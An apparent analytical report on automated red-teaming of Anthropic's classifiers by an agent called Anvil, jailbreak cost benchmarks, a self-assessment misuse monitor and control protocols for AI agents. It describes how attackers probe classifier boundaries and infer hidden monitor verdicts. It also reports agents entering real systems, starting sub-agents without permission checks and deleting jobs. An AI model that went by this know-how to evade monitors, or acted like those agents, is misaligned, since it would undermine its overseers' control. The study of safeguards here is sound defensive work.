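Access to scores, if Anvil had it, biases the comparison the other way. The bounty's rewards do too, because a program doesn't stop after earning one. The 24 combinations are also weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be, because they are the same eight questions asked three times, and successive classifiers probably share weaknesses. Still, if only the eight questions counted as separate tests and the two sides were equally good, Anvil would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 times.

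Ranking jailbreaks by severity is partly a matter of judgment. When Anthropic proposed a way to rate jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, it wrote that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. Here the company judged its own system against its own goal, and Radar Digital points out that the company presented no independent validation.

Anthropic also compared the two best universal jailbreak candidates that people had submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case, though the sample was very small.

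Anthropic had Claude sort samples of people's and Anvil's attempts into 54 strategies. People used 48 of them and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Anvil got the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

Human testers tried more kinds of attack, but Anvil usually carried out its attacks better. If Anthropic replaced its human testers with Anvil, it could miss a third of the known strategies. Those strategies look weaker than the rest today, but their low scores may only mean that the people who thought of them lacked the patience or skill to make them work.

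### Cyber tasks

A biology jailbreak only has to produce dangerous information, but in the cyber tests the target model had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. One benchmark uses old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Another uses old flaws in open-source software and requires the attacker to read a protected piece of text.

Outside experts were offered six tasks on each of four model endpoints, or 24 combinations. 智东西 gives these results:

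| | Outside experts | Anvil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations tried | 22 | 24 |
| Breaks reported | 11 | 24 |
| Breaks that met Anthropic's definition | 2 | 24 |

Anthropic rejected nine of the experts' breaks because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Its definition of a break requires the guarded model to complete every step itself. This is a reasonable rule for testing a safeguard, since the second model may have done the part that the safeguard was meant to prevent. But it makes no difference to a criminal which model wrote the code. If all 11 breaks count, the experts succeeded in half of the combinations they tried instead of 9%, and Anvil's success rate is twice theirs instead of 11 times.

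Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours of elapsed time to find its first break in each combination. Because Anvil runs sessions in parallel, the total search time may be far longer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with hours of human work.

Anthropic also measured how many more messages an attacker needs when the target has safeguards, by running Anvil on the same tasks with them on and off. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold. On the Chrome tasks, the hardest set, Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages per task to Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on.

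At a hypothetical five cents a message, an attack that takes 5,000 messages instead of 500 costs $250 instead of $25. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a criminal who expects to earn thousands. The extra messages help the operator more if they lead to bans. If the classifiers flag one message in ten and the operator closes each account at its tenth flag, an attacker who sends 5,000 messages loses 50 accounts.

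More than 84% of Anvil's sessions contained at least five consecutive attempts to find the classifier's boundary, a pattern that a monitor could look for by comparing related requests. Message counts leave out the lost accounts and the effort of avoiding such a monitor, so the 28-fold figure may understate how much harder safeguards make it to attack a live service.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

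Claude works through difficult problems in text that users don't see in full. Because this text would help anyone trying to copy the model's abilities, as in the distillation campaigns, Anthropic uses classifiers to keep it from leaking. To test the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a set of mathematics, science and programming tasks and graded how completely each answer revealed the hidden reasoning. It counted a leak as substantial if the answer scored above a fixed grade.

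| | Human experts | Anvil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in total | about 2.04 million | about 132,000 |
| Requests before the first substantial leak | about 102,200 | 435 |

The human experts needed a little over 27 hours to find their first leak, according to 智东西, which works out at about one request per second. They must have used scripts to send requests that quickly, so the test compares people who write scripts with a language model that can choose each request based on the last reply. Anvil's lead therefore can't come from sending requests faster.

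The ratio of 235 to 1 is imprecise because it depends on one event on each side. If both sides found leaks independently and at steady rates, a 90% interval for the true ratio would be about 12 to 4,500. The number of tasks on which Anvil succeeded depends less on luck. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak.

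Each of Anvil's requests also takes more computation than a scripted one, because Claude has to read the earlier replies and work out what to write. But even if each took ten times as much, Anvil would have found its first leak with less than a twentieth of the computation the script needed. The worst leaks that Anvil and the script found were about equally severe, and Anthropic claims an advantage here only in efficiency and in the number of tasks covered.

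### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and live traffic

Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of these reasoning classifiers. A full test took about a day, so the researchers built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Tests with the library took three hours and ranked the versions in the same order.

They tracked the classifiers in three ways. They replayed fixed attacks, let Anvil adapt its attacks to the defence, and measured how often real requests to Anthropic's programming interface succeeded in extracting reasoning. 智东西 reports these changes as Anthropic updated its safeguards:

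| Test | Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed attacks | Share missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive attacks, Opus 5.5 | Requests until half the sessions leaked | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive attacks, Fable 5.1 | Requests until half the sessions leaked | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic, Opus 5 | Extraction success rate | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic, Fable 5.1 | Extraction success rate | 33.8% | 0% |

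The miss rate on fixed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, while the number of requests Anvil needed only about tripled. A developer who only replayed old attacks would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. One would expect these results if the new classifiers had mostly learned to recognise known attacks and their close variants, so that an adaptive attacker could still succeed with something slightly different.

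Tripling the number of requests still adds to the cost of an attack. If the classifiers flag half of the requests and each account closes at its tenth flag, an attacker on Opus 5.5 would use about 450 accounts instead of 132. At $2 per account, that is $900 instead of $264.

The live figures come closest to what Anthropic wants to know, but they are the hardest to interpret. An operator can count only the extraction attempts it recognises, so the total omits unnoticed leaks. The meaning of the 0% also depends on the number of attempts. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of 0.03%. Some attackers may also have moved to other models. Anthropic acknowledges that it improved other protections during the same period, so it can't credit the whole fall to Anvil. It reports only a correlation between better results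 in Anvil's tests and fewer successful extractions in real traffic.

### What a reliable break costs

Anthropic's tests cover only its own models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested models from four developers under the same conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

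| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable break |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | Under $300, and $24 in its weakest domain |

The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of a universal jailbreak for the first two models, because FAR.AI's attacks hadn't produced one by that point. The true cost could be $15,000 or $1 million. The figures for Gemini and Grok are upper limits, because FAR.AI broke those models and someone with a better method might pay less.

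Any such price holds only for the methods that the testers tried. UK AISI's search cost only $330 in query fees against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. This is compatible with FAR.AI's estimate, since the classifiers had changed and the two amounts may not include the same expenses. But it shows how quickly a new method can make it cheaper to attack a system that had seemed expensive to break. Anvil also found severe jailbreaks in Anthropic's biology classifiers in the same year that Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

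Cost is still a more useful measure than success rate of who a safeguard will stop. Almost anyone who wants to misuse a model can afford $24, while a cost above $14,000 rules out most individuals but few governments or criminal organisations.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead measures the chance of a break within one attempt, for 54 models. On chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If each attempt cost ten cents and attempts were independent, one success would cost on average about $7 on GPT-6.2 Astra and less than $2 on Gemini 4 Neon.

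These amounts are far below FAR.AI's because they would buy a single success rather than a method that works reliably. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so its results may also resemble Anthropic's fixed-attack test more than Anthropic's adaptive one. They could therefore make a new model look safer than it would be against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

### A minimum standard

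FAR.AI's post is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker who can use any of several sufficiently capable models will pay only to break the one that is cheapest to break. If that costs $24, doubling the cost of breaking Claude doesn't affect this attacker. It matters only for tasks that the models that are cheaper to break can't do.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already run in production. A company that falls short therefore can't easily argue that the standard is impractical.

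Because of the same choice, the standard can raise the weakest models towards current practice but can't require a defence that nobody uses yet. Requiring a defence also doesn't guarantee that it works well. Two companies may both run an output classifier, but one may have trained it badly or set its threshold so high that it rarely flags anything. Developers would need to repeat the cost measurement after adopting the standard to find out whether it had helped.

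### Errors of automated judges

All these measurements depend on deciding which attacks succeeded. Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared such verdicts with human ones in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* and found that automated judges can overstate an attack's success rate by up to 213%. A true rate of 10% would then appear as about 31%. A common cause is attacks that barely get past a model's refusal, where the model complies in tone but gives an answer of no real use.

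Judge errors distort results most when the safeguard is strong. Take a judge that recognises every harmful answer but also wrongly accepts 0.4% of the harmless ones:

| Harmful answers among 10,000 | Successes the judge reports | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 2,032 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 60 | 200% |

The same judge is nearly accurate for the weak safeguard but triples the apparent success rate against the strong one. A leaderboard that relied on this judge would understate how much harder the strong safeguard is to break.

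Adaptive searches make this worse. If an attacking model receives the judge's score and adjusts its attacks to raise it, the search will turn up answers the judge overrates as well as answers that are really harmful. Limbach and colleagues trained their own attacker on one judge's scores, so they checked its results with a second judge and with people. They also counted an answer as a success only if it scored above 0.8 out of 1, since earlier work found that a stricter threshold reduces false successes.

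Anvil's three sets of tests differ in how much they need a judge. In the cyber tasks, a program can check whether the attack code ran or the protected text came out. For leaks of reasoning, Anthropic can compare the answer with the hidden text. The biology tests depend on a judge because nobody will carry out the instructions to see whether they work. If Anvil could see the severity scores during its search and the bounty participants couldn't, part of its lead in the 23 biology comparisons may come from tailoring its answers to the judge's scoring. Experts could test this by rating both sets of answers without knowing which side produced them.

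## Anthropic's self-assessment monitor and the monitoring of AI agents

Anvil, like nearly every attacker so far, chose each request after seeing the result of the last one. An asynchronous monitor removes part of that feedback, because it reviews conversations afterwards and doesn't show users the results. In October 2026, Anthropic described such a monitor, called self-assessment, in which Claude judges its own conversations.

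After each reply, the system gives Claude a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). The user doesn't see any of this, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

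The method needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory. A separate classifier would have to read a 20,000-token conversation from the start, while Claude has to read only the new instruction and write a few tokens. This adds under 2% to computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%, but the later design with a probe adds about 1%.

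### Results and limits

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with those of a stronger language model instructed to act as a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those that most urgently needed human review. These figures measure agreement between two models. A harmful conversation that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss, and some of the "false positives" may be misuse that only Fable 5 noticed.

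In a test of four model sizes, also at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of them, including more than 80% of the fraud. A guard model trained only to recognise fixed categories would probably have done much worse.

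Claude learned the task from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that applied Anthropic's full safety rules to example conversations. Anthropic first trained Claude to reproduce these assessments, then rewarded it for getting the format, verdict, categories and refusal status right and for setting a priority close to Mythos Preview's. As 凤凰网 points out, Claude can therefore inherit Mythos Preview's blind spots. A second limit, according to the report, is that a model that deceives people in its replies could also deceive them in its assessments.

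O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, adds that a jailbreak may still be influencing Claude when it assesses the conversation. A separate moderation model understands less of the context, but the attacker hasn't already jailbroken it. Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other classifiers, which reduces this problem.

The monitor has been running since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. It flagged a single customer for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

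### A million harmless conversations

At a 1% false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false flags. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, that is about 830 hours of work, or a full work week for 21 people. The share of flags that point to real misuse depends on how common misuse is. The table shows this for different numbers of harmful conversations added to the million harmless ones, assuming the monitor catches 78% of the harmful ones.

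| Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 78 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 780 | 10,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 10,000 | 44% |

Each night, Anthropic's system therefore groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team, instead of having people read every flag. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 users with 20 each, and reviewers look only at users with at least three flags of any priority. If false flags are independent, about one harmless user in 1,000 gets three or more, so reviewers check about 50 harmless accounts instead of 10,000 conversations. A user with 20 harmful conversations is almost certain to reach three flags.

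This works less well for small-scale misuse. A user with three harmful conversations has a 47% chance of getting all three flagged. False flags also cluster on people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists. A company with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 1,000 false flags, so for large customers an operator has to look at the rate of flags as well as the number.

### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block

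A 1% false-positive rate would be high for a filter that blocks requests. Anthropic's redesigned Constitutional Classifiers refused only 0.05% of live traffic. Mistaken blocking can also affect a whole field. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, and Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. When a silent monitor wrongly flags a request, a reviewer spends time on it and the user loses some privacy, but the user still gets an answer.

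Self-assessment was also weak as a blocking filter, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in Anthropic's test. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) attributes this to attackers being able to see when a request is blocked, reword it and try again.

When conversations are reviewed afterwards, the harmful answer has already gone out. That may be acceptable for a scam that needs weeks of help, because the operator can close the account before the scammers finish, but not for a single answer that is dangerous by itself. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers for the worst risks and offline monitoring as a separate layer, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may still be caught by the monitoring and lose the account.

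### What an attacker can still learn

Even if a monitor returns no verdicts, an attacker can learn something about it from how the operator acts on its findings. The table shows the most an attacker could learn this way by sending 20 requests a day from one account for 30 days.

| Operator's reaction | What the attacker sees | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks each flagged request | 600 verdicts | 600 bits |
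| Bans a flagged account the same night | The date of the ban, or no ban | 5 bits |
| Bans flagged accounts at the end of the month | A ban or no ban | 1 bit |
| Does nothing visible | Nothing | 0 bits |

Banning accounts at the end of the month reveals less than the other kind of ban, but it lets an account flagged on the first day send another 580 requests. An attacker could also learn more by paying for more accounts, up to 1,000 bits from monthly bans on 1,000 accounts. Anthropic reports that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards, so an operator should assume that someone is tracking bans.

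Response times can also reveal a verdict. If an operator sends only suspicious requests to a slower second check, the user can infer from a longer wait that the first check flagged the request. Self-assessment avoids this because it runs after every reply.

Later refusals are harder to interpret. Anthropic updates its blocking classifiers using data from asynchronous monitoring, according to a passage of its scaling policy reproduced by ConductAtlas. If a request gets an answer in June and a refusal in July, the attacker can tell that the filter has changed, perhaps because someone noticed the first request. But filters also change for other reasons. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's safeguards on a Wednesday but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Releasing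 updates in batches makes it even harder to connect a new refusal to a particular request.

Hiding verdicts disadvantages honest users. In June 2026, Anthropic made some of Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after complaints. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes the company's warning that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. Visible refusals also let outsiders measure a filter's side effects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

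### Monitoring Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic also monitors the AI agents that its staff use for programming and research. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring of these agents from blocking interventions. The blocking interventions include sandboxes that isolate an agent from other systems, classifiers that can stop an action, and reviews of code changes before they take effect.

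Two asynchronous monitors based on Claude Opus models read samples of internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's cybersecurity findings, lists sampling rates of 100% for one kind of agent traffic and 25%, 0.2% and 0.02% for others. An automated step then removes false alarms and leaves about 50 records of agent activity a week for researchers to read.

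Sampling finds repeated behaviour well but often misses rare events. At a sampling rate of 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten similar actions. At 0.2%, the chance is 2% for ten actions and 18% for 100. A single destructive action in lightly sampled traffic will almost certainly go unread, so a developer needs a control that can block it.

According to the same blog post, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In three of that summer's incidents, Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company found these only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, and doubts that its monitors would notice the next problem.

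Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors internal tests in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

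### Eleven months without blocking or logs

The risk report also describes a failure that neither layer caught. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking help with known biological or chemical weapons.

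The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off blocking, which can be reasonable for trusted testers, but it also turned off the logging of flags. Reviewers therefore received no flags from the contractor platforms, just as they would have if nobody had misused them.

Anthropic still had the conversations themselves, so it could review them later. Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written, and marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

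| Source of the transcript | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 1.3 million flags on 133 million exchanges, so this review must have used a much stricter standard. That left few enough transcripts for people to read but may have caused the review to miss borderline cases.

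Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A silent monitor is especially prone to this kind of failure because outsiders can't tell whether it is working. Y-Security's *Test Defenses Against Application Misuse* (2026), a guide for security testers, warns that an application may respond to an attack only by changing its logs or watching more closely. A tester who sees no reaction can't distinguish such an application from one with no defence, so the owner has to check from the inside.

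*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the incident, recommends that developers leave logging enabled when they turn off blocking and regularly send known bad inputs through the system to check that the expected alarms go off. A daily test of this kind on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the problem within a day.

### Lessons for control protocols

Designers of control protocols assume that the AI system itself may be trying to cause harm, so they have to consider what it could learn from a monitor. They can start by counting the verdicts that reach the system, including those it receives through blocked actions and ended tasks. Verdicts used in training also count, because a verdict that affects a model's reward can change its later behaviour even if the model never sees the verdict as text. Anthropic built a version of its new classifier for reinforcement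 learning, in which models learn from rewards, and modified it to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

Flags also need consequences. Suppose a monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful action. An agent that can keep trying within one task then has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful action past the monitor in 20 attempts. If the first flag ends the task, the agent's chance is 5% per task. If the developer also suspends the model after three confirmed flags across all tasks, the agent has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once before the suspension.

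The 14% figure holds only if the developer responds before the next attempt. If 100 agents each make one attempt before anyone reads the flags, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. An asynchronous monitor can't prevent that, however accurate its reviewers are, so irreversible actions need to be blocked or to require a person's approval first.

Keeping the deployed monitor private prevents attackers from searching a copy of it offline for weaknesses. Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of the public risk report to keep them out of search results and future training data. It let a researcher from the evaluation organisation METR attack the system for three weeks, who found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Self-assessment can't be private in the same sense, because the model under review is also the reviewer. If the model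 may be dishonest, the protocol also needs a separate monitor.

Logs matter even when the monitor works. In another incident from the risk report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered this when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this.

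Keeping logs conflicts with some customers' privacy requirements. Anthropic is moving towards storing data for 30 days on its most capable models, since some misuse is visible only across many requests. For customers who don't allow it to retain their data, it began a public beta in November of a system that looks for such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud, as described in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Logging internal agents raises fewer privacy objections, so a developer has less reason not to log their activity.

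### How agents differ from outside attackers

An outside attacker can keep notes, buy accounts and return after a ban, but an agent usually starts each task without memories of earlier ones unless its developer gives it stored notes or a shared workspace. Calculations based on query budgets therefore overstate what a single agent can learn in deployment. They may understate what a model can learn during training, which can involve far more feedback than anyone could collect through an account.

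Independence is also a worse assumption for agents than for people. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so if a monitor misses an action by one copy, it may miss the same action by all the others. But catching one copy also gives the developer evidence about every other copy, whereas catching one fraudulent customer reveals little about the next. The developer can then suspend all the copies without working out which accounts belong together.

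Unlike an email provider dealing with a spammer, developers can rerun a model in the same situation, inspect its internal activations and often read its reasoning. But Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this significantly reduces confidence that a model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

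Finally, an agent can cause damage without working against its monitor. If Anthropic is right about the deleted jobs, the agent that deleted them made a mistake. Hiding verdicts doesn't stop a careless agent, because it isn't looking for the decision boundary. Preventing such mistakes depends on whether the monitor covers the agent's work and whether anything can stop a destructive action before it runs.
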